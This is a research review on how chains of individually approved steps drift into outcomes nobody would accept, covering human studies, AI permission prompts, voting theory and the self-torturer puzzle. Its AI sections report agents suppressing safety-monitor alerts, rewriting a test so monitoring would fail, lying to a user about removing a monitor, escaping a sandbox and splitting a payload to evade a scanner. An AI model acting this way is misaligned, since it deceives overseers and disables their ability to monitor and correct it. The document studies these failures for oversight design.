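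Milgram did not compare the 15-volt steps with a machine that started at 450 volts, so his results can't show how much the gradual increase contributed to obedience. As the voltage rose, the learner's reactions also got worse, the teacher had spent longer on the task, and the experimenter, a figure of scientific authority, kept telling the teacher to continue. The teachers were also following orders, whereas an approver has the authority to refuse.

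Dominic Packer's 2008 analysis of eight of Milgram's experiments is more useful for designing oversight. Participants who disobeyed were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. The step from 135 to 150 volts was no larger than any other. People stopped there because the situation had changed in kind, which fits Schelling's view that a clear line is easier to defend than a point on a continuous range. However, many participants continued past 150 volts, so a clear line gives people an occasion to stop but doesn't ensure that they will.

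### More money for a failing project

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, comes closer to the situation of a manager, or of President Johnson in July 1965. Staw asked business students to act as a financial executive and give $10 million in development money to one of a company's two product divisions. They then saw five years of results and had another $20 million to divide between the divisions. Other students were told that a different executive had made the first choice.

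Students who had chosen a division themselves and then saw it do badly gave it about $13 million on average, while each of the other three groups averaged less than $10 million. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing project to justify having backed it, and psychologists now call this escalation of commitment.

The experiment has a mixed record of replication. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated it online in Polish. They analyzed the answers of 365 people, about 50% more than in the original and enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. People gave more money to divisions that were doing well, and it made no difference whether they had made the first choice themselves. Neither skill with numbers nor a habit of reflection predicted who would escalate.

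In the original study, Staw asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this out, partly because they thought writing would improve people's memory of the material and confuse the results. If escalation depends on having defended a choice in writing, their version would miss it. This is speculation, but it fits the suggestion in the essay experiments that people can persuade themselves by writing, and it would be easy to test.

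The other attempts don't settle the matter. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used methods from experimental economics, and its participants did react differently to bad news when they were responsible for the first investment and when the news came with a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance, and reported "partial support" for Staw's findings.

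The wider literature offers more support for what economists call the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't recover decide whether to continue. David Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies in 2012 and found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more after spending more time and money. A review of published work may overstate such effects, since researchers often don't publish null results. Hypothetical questions may also mislead. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed the sunk-cost effect in imaginary scenarios and the reverse effect in a task that measured their actual behavior.

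The bigger gap for cumulative drift is that most escalation studies end after one further decision. Someone who puts in extra money once might do it again, or might feel that the project has now had its chance. The few studies with repeated decisions have conflicting results. In the first experiment of their mixed 2022 replication, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt found no evidence that escalation stayed stable over time.

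The research also gives only modest support to the common safeguard of bringing in a reviewer who did not make the first decision. Staw's results suggest that this should help, since students who inherited a failing division did not favor that division. But in the Polish experiment, participants who had made the first choice behaved no worse than those who had not, so a new reviewer would have brought no such benefit there. A new reviewer may still be useful for other reasons, such as taking a fresh look at the original plan.

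### Lucky escapes

NASA's managers kept flying partly because earlier flights had returned safely. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this reasoning in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, some of whom worked for NASA, read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made some questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

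Dillon and Tinsley then had people operate an imaginary rover on Mars and decide whether to drive on when a storm might damage it. People who knew of earlier lucky escapes were more willing to drive. They seem to have felt safer, although they had been given the odds and the escapes should not have changed their view of the risk. Had the odds been unknown, their greater willingness would have been reasonable, because each safe trip would have been a little evidence that the danger was low.

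In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published a way to reverse the effect. They used scenarios about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk after a near miss if they understood it as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions if the description made clear that disaster had almost happened. Both descriptions fit the missing tile on Atlantis in 1988, since the orbiter survived, but perhaps only by luck.

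In the migration, the agent requesting approval could tell a manager that the backup had been off for three weeks without a problem, or that for three weeks a single failed disk would have destroyed every customer record. Both reports are accurate, but the research suggests that the manager would be more likely to turn the backup on again after reading the second. Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers and from hypothetical decisions, so the size of the effect in real organizations is uncertain, but asking for the second kind of report takes almost no effort.

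### What an overseer can count on

The near-miss research gives the firmest practical guidance of the work described here because it compares two ways of presenting the same facts to someone who must decide what to do next. An overseer can also expect spending on a project to make people keener to continue it, often though not reliably, and an earlier approval to sometimes make the next one slightly more likely. None of these effects is strong or consistent enough to predict what a particular reviewer will do with a particular request.

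The most important claim about cumulative drift, that reviewers will accept in small steps a change they would refuse all at once, remains unproven. It may well be true, and the shuttle engineers' behavior was consistent with it. To test it properly, researchers would need to show some real approvers a long series of requests and others the total change at the start, and pay both groups for good decisions rather than for approvals. Both groups would need equal practice with the original standard, which the penny-jar design did not provide. A third group should see the series with a running total beside each request. If the running total lowered approvals to the level of the group that saw the whole change at once, the problem would be mainly missing information, which is much easier to fix than a bias.

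## What has been measured in AI agents and their human approvers

AI coding agents produce some of the data that the laboratory studies lack. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes software by running commands on a developer's computer. In its original default mode, it asked for permission before every command and file change. Developers therefore approve long series of small requests in their ordinary work, and Anthropic can count their answers.

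### How people answer permission prompts

Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. At that rate, long runs of approvals are not unusual. If each of the forty requests in the data migration independently had a 97 percent chance of approval, the managers would approve all forty about 30 percent of the time, even if their standards never changed.

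To test whether people would catch a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a coding environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than a person, checks each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved, but allowed 6 that testers had refused. Another 110, about one in ten, got past both.

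The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random. If the placement wasn't random, the testers' rate may have dropped because those who reached a fiftieth prompt were the fastest clickers.

The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. These problems could shrink the gap between 14 and 89 percent but are unlikely to close it. Anthropic also looked at real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This comparison is weaker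 because users were not randomly assigned to a mode.

None of this measures whether approvers miss harm that builds up across requests. One dangerous command among routine ones is an abrupt jump, like the $14 estimate that followed ten accurate ones in the penny-jar study. An experiment on cumulative drift would need commands that are each acceptable and a combined result that isn't. Still, people who don't read requests can't judge their combined effect, so the low catch rate makes it more likely that drift would go unnoticed. The classifier's 89 percent doesn't measure detection of cumulative drift either. Auto mode counts blocked actions and returns to asking the user after three in a row or twenty in a session, but Anthropic describes no similar count of the actions it allows.

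Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections surely reflect taste, since a developer may want a different design without thinking the first one dangerous. But the difference suggests that people exercise more judgment when they see a whole piece of work, and the start-to-end test depends on that judgment.

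By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had also written a standing rule that approves certain commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Such a rule makes one approval permanent, so users are no longer prompted to review later actions of that kind. Some rules allow any command, and others allow any Python program, which is nearly as permissive. The usage figures describe all users together and do not show whether individual users widen their rules step by step.

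### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, treat "approval fatigue" as part of a larger problem. Someone supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal, judge each step as an expert and remember what the agent has already done, while new text arrives faster than they can read it. Over time, people who leave the work to an agent may lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues trace this idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described in 1983 the "irony of automation" that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They also warn that careless approvals could end up in the human feedback that companies use to train later models.

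They cite a finding that experienced developers who oversaw coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Such developers may check the plan carefully and then miss where the work drifts from it.

The paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from people using chatbots. Anthropic's figures support the claim about fatigue within a session, but they can't be used to test the slower loss of skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, has also identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

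If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked this out in a simulation with 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. The chance that the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, catches half of the dangerous ones by the fiftieth, and bottoms out at 20 percent from the sixty-fifth. When the system sent everything to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64 percent, 42 percent got through.

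Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to real people. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start, which suggests a much lower curve. Fewer prompts would help reviewers like them, but even preventing fatigue altogether would raise their catch rate only from about 5 percent to about 17 percent.

### Goal drift in the agents

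An agent can also depart from its instructions without anyone approving the change. Researchers use the term goal drift when an agent's behavior moves away from its assigned goal over a long task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured this in a stock-trading simulation. Language models ran a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to favor companies with low emissions. The drift score at each step was

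GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that conflict with it) / total budget

The score is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when all of it works against the goal. It is always measured against the assigned goal, so gradual change doesn't shift the baseline.

Most of the newer models resisted pressure well but had trouble when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. The researchers also ran a version of the experiment in a simulated emergency room.

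| Test | What happened before scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure alone | Nothing; each model ran the fund for 30 steps | Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted noticeably |
| Takeover after drift | GPT-4o-mini drifted for 30 steps, then another model took over for 10 | Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further; only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently |
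| Takeover after a temporary goal | GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps on a temporary goal of cutting emissions and 10 more after it should have returned to profit | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal within 10 steps |
| Emergency-room takeover | GPT-4o-mini ran the patient queue under pressure | Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift |

The failures after the temporary goal come closest to cumulative drift. Most of the models recognized that they should now pursue profit, and they put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks. But they didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Anyone who checked only the latest purchases would have found nothing wrong, although the portfolio still broke the instructions. Those instructions explicitly required the models to use the entire budget, including stocks they already held. When the researchers left that requirement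 out of the test of takeover after drift, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully.

Some models also kept acting as they had before after their instructions changed. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting did much better.

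These results come from simple settings in which the models always chose between two goals and the right choice was fairly clear. Each trading test had only ten runs. In the emergency room setting, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first and "drift" meant treating the sickest first, so a low drift score there does not clearly indicate good behavior. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. No person approved the trades, so the study shows that agents can continue a departure they inherit, but not whether an overseer would let them.

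In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), goal drift mostly means wasted effort. In one example, an agent that needed to identify an actress found her in its first search, then ran three more searches about the same film. The researchers trained a second model to supervise an agent and redirect it when it strayed. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained supervisor raised scores by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task, while an untrained one raised them by 1.84 points. The benchmarks scored answers rather than drift, so some of the gain may have come from the second model helping with the questions.

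*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that researchers increasingly score individual steps, because a single pass or fail at the end reveals little about a long run. Scoring steps makes it easier to see where an agent made a mistake, but a test that scores each step separately can miss drift for the same reason the migration managers did.

Some quotable figures on drift come from simulations without real agents. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives a 42 percent fall in task success, from 87.3 to 50.6 percent, for multi-agent systems that drift over long periods. Rath calls this a projection. It comes from 847 simulated workflows that modeled the behavior of GPT-4 and Claude models, so it depends on the simulation's assumptions. Rath also reports that the fall is statistically significant, but this is not evidence about real agents, because a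 researcher can make almost any difference built into a simulation significant by running it enough times.

### Incidents at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the system that monitors its agents for misbehavior. Zorz (2026) describes both cases in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. In the first, a researcher asked an agent to build tests from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace messaging app, and told it not to post there while searching. When the monitor stalled, the agent first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. A helper agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its decision and ordered the alerts suppressed, and the helper emptied the lists of people who received them. The monitor kept recording problems but alerted no one. The main agent told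 the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

The agents applied an instruction to something it was never meant to cover, after considering the correct reading. This was mainly one large step, with no series of approvals leading up to it.

The second case looks more like accumulation. A user asked an agent to copy some code from a reference version. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor, but when it passed the job to a helper, it loosened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. The agent and the helper both took the looser wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that would fail if monitoring were present. The agent reported that the work was finished, and when the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

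Each change made the next one easier, as in Vaughan's cycle, but they all happened within one job and no person approved any of them. If the user had seen the original instruction beside the final code, the conflict would have been obvious. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI dates the first incident to October 3 and the discovery of the second to October 6. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

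OpenAI has suggested that the behavior may be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation. It plans to restart agents from the same point many times and see how often they do the same thing. This may help researchers distinguish a tendency to evade monitoring from a misunderstanding, which they often cannot do from the log of a single run. Nobody could rerun the Thiokol managers' decision in this way.

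In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had warned in July that a sequence of acceptable-looking steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. Its example, however, was deliberate salami-slicing rather than unplanned drift. A model got around a security scanner by splitting up something the scanner would have blocked as a whole, and openly stated that this was the purpose.

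In another run from the July account, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment, found one, and posted them to GitHub. It made many attempts, but the breach was a single clear violation. OpenAI also reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This finding bears more directly on gradual drift, but the company published no figures for it.

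### METR's catalogue

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Twenty-five cases involved some of both. Examples of overreach in a METR progress report (2026) include breaking out of a restricted environment and using resources the agent was not meant to have.

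The overreach score measures how far an agent went, so it can't distinguish one large step from twenty small ones. METR looked for agents that knowingly exceeded their limits, so its definition also excludes much of this kind of drift. The migration agent would not qualify because it asked permission for everything. The 44 cases also can't show how common overreach is. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the ones it found most interesting, and 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models.

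METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. OpenAI's October cases make those findings less reassuring. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, METR called for independent investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Such investigations could also establish the order of an agent's steps, as the Rogers Commission did for the O-rings.

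### Rehberger's argument about companies

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in 2025 that companies are normalizing deviance in their use of AI (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). Language models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker hides commands in something the model reads (prompt injection). Companies let these models take consequential actions anyway. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their checks and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

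Mulloy reasoned similarly from 24 safe flights, but companies have far more trials to count. By the same calculation, 1,000 uneventful sessions would rule out a failure rate above about 0.3 percent per session, at 95 percent confidence. This works only if future sessions resemble past ones. An attacker can choose when to strike, so 1,000 sessions without an attack are very weak evidence about what would happen during one.

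Anthropic's move to auto mode at first looks like an example of what Rehberger describes. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode in March as a research preview and described asking for approval of every command as a safe default. Anthropic made auto mode available to all users in July. In August, less than five months after the preview began, auto mode replaced approval of every command as the default for new sessions on several plans. Anthropic staff told Willison that "almost every single person uses auto mode" inside the company (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

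But Anthropic also had outsiders attack the system, so it did not rely only on a lack of incidents. In one evaluation, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. These were 72 scenarios run ten times each, so if the repeats add little information, the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 4 percent on new scenarios. The attackers had also tuned their methods against an older model. In separate tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12 percent of cases before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. Like the charity's fluoride tests, these tests could have given unfavorable results, which makes them better grounds for relaxing a rule than a few months without incidents.

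Anthropic's choice of comparison is more open to criticism. The company set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The original standard was presumably a person who reads each command, and by 2026 actual users fell far short of that. Auto mode clearly improves on current practice, but the comparison can't show how safe it is relative to an attentive reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

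To test Rehberger's claim across companies, researchers would need dated records of which actions required a person's approval, when each company relaxed a rule, and what evidence it had at the time. If he is right, companies mostly relaxed rules after quiet periods and often responded to incidents by reclassifying the behavior as acceptable. OpenAI's handling of its long-running model is some evidence against him, because the company paused access after the incidents it described in July and restored it only after building new safeguards. It has since been adjusting the new monitor to interrupt people less often. Those adjustments would count as normalization rather than learning if the monitor no longer caught what it was built to catch, which OpenAI could check by replaying the original incidents after each adjustment.

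## How sound single steps can lead to a bad total

Drift can happen even when approvers are careful. An approver can read every request, apply a sensible rule each time, and still allow a total that nobody would have accepted. This differs from the case of Anthropic's testers, most of whom let a dangerous command through and many of whom had probably stopped reading the prompts.

### Small percentages and small risks

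Suppose a manager approves any change that adds no more than 5 percent to a system's current running cost. If every change adds the full 5 percent, the cost after *n* changes is 1.05^*n* times the original. The cost first exceeds double at the 15th change, when it reaches 2.08 times the original, even though every approval followed the rule.

Small risks also accumulate. If each step has an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of 200 steps does so is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent. If all the steps instead depend on one hidden fault that is either present or absent, the total could stay at 0.5 percent. An approver who doesn't know how the risks are related can say only that the total lies between 0.5 and 100 percent.

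A 63 percent risk could still be worth taking for a large enough benefit. But if each step saves three hours of work and the harm would lose 1,000 hours, the 200 steps save 600 hours against an expected loss of about 633. Even the first step was not worth taking, because it saved three hours against an expected loss of five, which the approver missed by treating a 0.5 percent risk as zero.

If the steps don't affect one another, a series of gains should add up to a gain, so a bad total means at least one step did more harm than good. Philosophers disagree about whether this holds for every series.

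### The self-torturer

The standard example is from Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating). Each week he may try out all the settings, but he must then either stay at his current one or move up by one and receive $10,000. He can never permanently return to a lower setting.

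Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, lists Quinn's assumptions. The important ones are:

- The man can't feel any difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers to move up one and take the money.
- He would rather stay at 0 with nothing than live at 1,000 with $10 million.
- He has the willpower to stop at any setting.
- What he ought to do depends only on which of his options he prefers.

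Together, these seem to imply that he should move up every week. But after 1,000 weeks he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. His preferences form a loop, since he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers the lowest setting to the highest.

The puzzle resembles the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but someone who keeps applying this rule must eventually call a single grain a heap. Most philosophers conclude that the rule fails at some grain, though nobody can say which. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that "one more setting is always worth it" is false in the same way.

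Elson illustrates this with precise but arbitrary numbers. Each setting adds 5 units of well-being through money, while the pain at setting *s* subtracts roughly 1.33^*s* units in total. The move from 9 to 10 adds about 4.3 units of pain, so it is worthwhile. The move from 10 to 11 adds about 5.7, so the man should stop at 10. By setting 16 he is worse off than when he started. Real preferences are less exact, so the best stopping point is a vague range of settings.

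In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Arntzenius and McCarthy question whether neighboring settings really feel the same. Suppose the man repeatedly describes his pain at each setting during the trial periods. He describes 0 and 1,000 differently, so somewhere in between, two neighboring settings must differ in how often he uses each description. Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* gives an example in which he calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent. The expected pain has risen, and he should weigh that rise against the money even though he can't feel the change on a single try.

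In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore go further and find a contradiction in the setup. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it on the way up, setting 1,000 would be painless. They compare the man to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Most small increases don't change its reading, but at some point it changes from 0 to 1.

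They also explain why the mistake is tempting even if each step hurts slightly more. People often simplify a choice by ignoring any feature on which the options are nearly equal. The pain at neighboring settings is nearly equal, so the man ignores it and looks at the money. After 1,000 such choices, he has ignored all the pain. The managers in the data migration could have made this mistake by comparing a little extra access with a day's delay.

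As a remedy, Voorhoeve and Binmore propose comparing each setting with a distant one. The man might value setting 11, which comes with $110,000, at $60,000 more than staying at 0, but pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, even though it comes with $7.49 million. These values put the settings in a consistent order, which his step-by-step choices could not do.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with a case in which measuring each step more carefully doesn't help. Suppose every cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. A smoker with stable preferences who weighs cigarettes one at a time then faces the same choice each time, and so must smoke either always or never. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit.

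In their view, whether a step is reasonable can depend on whether it belongs to a series. A man with mild back pain should accept $100,000 for one injection that makes it imperceptibly worse, even if his pain is already at a level where the self-torturer should stop. They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets the earlier weeks and expects no further offers. Each of his choices is reasonable given what he knows, but he still ends up in agony. The migration managers were in a similar position whenever a request reached them as a one-off.

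On all the replies, the man should stop well short of 1,000, but they differ on where. The last column applies each reply to a person approving a series of requests.

| View | Where the man should stop | What an approver would need |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | At a reasonable setting chosen in advance | A limit set before the first request |
| Arntzenius and McCarthy | Just before the next rise in expected pain outweighs the money | Records that reveal small harms |
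| Voorhoeve and Binmore | At the setting he values most when he compares each with a distant one | A comparison with a state far from the current one |
| Tenenbaum and Raffman | At any acceptable setting, planned or not | Knowledge that the request is part of a series |
| Elson | Anywhere in the blurred zone around the best setting | A rough idea of where the gains run out |

Tenenbaum and Raffman see nothing irrational in planning to stop at 25 and then stopping at 26. They are criticizing the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thought that someone who abandons his plan at 25 has little reason to expect to keep any later one. They may be right about an ideally rational person, but an organization has more reason to share Bratman's worry, because whoever argued for 26 can use the same argument for 27.

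Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, defends the idea that there is a single best setting by comparing it to the best level of pollution, beyond which each extra unit does more harm than good. But he doubts that advice to stop there would help anyone wearing the device. The man can learn what it is like to live with the pain and the money only by doing so, and he may not recognize the best setting until he has passed it. This would matter much less if he could turn the dial back.

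### Majorities that go in circles

When several people approve changes, the total can be bad even if no one misjudges a step. Suppose three people vote honestly on changes to a plan, starting from version A. From best to worst, voter 1 ranks the versions C, B, A, D; voter 2 ranks them B, A, D, C; and voter 3 ranks them A, D, C, B.

| Proposed change | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
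| From A to B | Yes | Yes | No | Passes 2–1 |
| From B to C | Yes | No | Yes | Passes 2–1 |
| From C to D | No | Yes | Yes | Passes 2–1 |

The group ends up with D, although all three voters prefer A. Each voter has a consistent ranking and was on the winning side twice. All three would choose A in a final vote between D and A, but A could then lose to B, because a majority still prefers B to A.

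Foresight would help more. Suppose the voters know the whole sequence of proposals and one another's rankings, and the first refusal ends the process. They can see that accepting C will lead to D. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer B to D, so they reject C, and the group stops at B, which two of its three members prefer to the original. The group reaches D only if its members judge each proposal on its own.

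McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome. The result holds when the options vary continuously along at least two dimensions, each voter prefers options closer to a personal ideal, and voters choose honestly between two options at a time by simple majority. It also requires that every option lose to at least one other.

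Suppose three villages lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and a district plans to build a clinic in the center, 10 km from each. Every village wants the clinic closer. If the site were reflected across the line through two of the villages, it would be exactly as far from both as before. A site just short of that mirror point is slightly closer to both, so they outvote the third village. If whoever sets the agenda does this with each pair in turn, the clinic ends up about 20, 26 and 36 km from the three villages. All three are then much farther from the clinic than they were at the start, even though a majority approved each move.

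The last of these steps is large, moving the clinic about 40 km. McKelvey's theorem guarantees a path, but it doesn't guarantee that each change along it is too small to notice. The theorem also depends on conditions that would fail if the villages lay along a single straight road. In that case, a site in the middle village would beat every other site, and votes could not lead away from it.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that voters' preferences need not depend on distance. Continuous preferences are generally enough, provided no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Feld, Grofman and Miller then found significant limits on what an agenda-setter can do. Moving a group toward the center of its members' ideals is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the center.

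People can also reach an outcome they all dislike without voting at all, as the travelers did in Alfred Kahn's example of the railway to Ithaca. Futility Closet says their daily choices were too small to express their wish to keep the line. Suppose 2,000 residents would each have paid $20 a year to keep the train available for snowy days, and the line was losing $30,000 a year. Keeping it open would have been worth $40,000 a year to them, but the railway sold tickets only for trips. A resident who drove on a dry day was making a sensible choice about how to travel that day. Kahn's "tyranny of small decisions" can therefore arise without an agenda-setter or confused travelers, as long as there is a benefit that none of the small decisions takes into account.

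### Steps that change the next decision

The self-torturer's offer stays the same every week, and the three voters never change their rankings. In practice, however, one approval often changes the cost of the next or people's attitudes toward it. The law professor Eugene Volokh catalogued ways this happens in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003).

Sound steps can lead to a bad total when the first step makes the second easier. The classic case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, a blog serialization of the article, is gun registration. Someone might support registration and oppose confiscation, but a government with a list of owners could confiscate guns more easily. A legislature that once thought confiscation impractical might then vote for it without having changed its view of guns. In the migration, creating logins for helper agents similarly made it easier to give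 them more work.

People also tolerate small changes because each one seems too minor to fight over, and anyone who objects can look unreasonable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes a possible example. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that there was a "slippery slope" to a total ban on smoking in public places. She said the commission was mainly concerned about minors' access to cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants. This sequence alone doesn't show that the first step helped cause the ban, because attitudes to smoking may have been changing anyway.

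Volokh's third mechanism involves multi-peaked preferences, which means that some people like both ends of a scale better than the middle. Suppose a town of 100 voters is considering street cameras:

- 35 voters want cameras that record, and would accept live viewing over nothing.
- 35 want live viewing only, and would rather have no cameras than recording.
- 30 want no cameras, but think that cameras which don't record are a waste of money.

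Live viewing beats no cameras by 70 to 30. Once the cameras are up, recording beats live viewing by 65 to 35. Yet the town would have rejected recording cameras by 65 to 35 if it had voted on them at the start. The votes can go in a circle, even though the options lie along a single line, because the 30 voters in the last group prefer both ends of the scale to the middle. The 35 who wanted only live viewing voted for the first step and ended up with the result they liked least. They would have done better to oppose the cameras altogether unless they could secure a reliable ban on recording.

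*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* argues instead that the slope is first of all one of arguments, because actions in law, ethics and public policy usually need reasons. If the manager lets the agent merge near-identical customer records because "the difference is only a typing error", the agent can use the same reason to merge a wider range of records, so a reason that also explains where to stop is safer.

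### When a slippery-slope argument fails

One example is enough to prove that sound steps can lead to a bad total, but it doesn't show how often they do. That depends on facts about actual approvers, such as whether their preferences are circular, who controls the agenda, and whether one approval makes the next more likely. To find out, researchers would need to compare cases in which approvers granted the first step with similar cases in which they refused it.

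A slippery-slope argument goes beyond possibility. It advises people to refuse an acceptable step A because it may lead to a bad outcome B. In the introduction to his series on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh objects both to people who think the phrase settles an argument and to people who dismiss every such argument as a fallacy. If the only concern about A is that it may lead to B, refusing makes sense when

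gain from A < (chance of B after approving A − chance of B after refusing A) × loss from B

Suppose A is worth 10 units, B would cause a loss of 100, and approving A raises the chance of B from 30 to 35 percent. Approving A adds an expected loss of 5, so A is worth approving. Someone who counted the whole 35 percent would put the loss at 35 and wrongly refuse. If B is just as likely either way, it gives no reason to refuse A.

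A long chain of predictions is also less likely to come true than it sounds. If the predicted outcome requires ten further approvals, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. People who warn of a slippery slope often describe every step as likely without multiplying the probabilities.

A step is harder to judge when the approver expects to decide the later steps herself. Portmore contrasts two rules for the self-torturer's first week. Under one, he should move up because he could stop at setting 1, while under the other he shouldn't, because he would in fact carry on to 1,000. Under Quinn's assumptions the two rules contradict each other, and Portmore rejects both. An approver can partly avoid the problem by setting a limit that she can't easily lift later, which makes her less likely to carry on.

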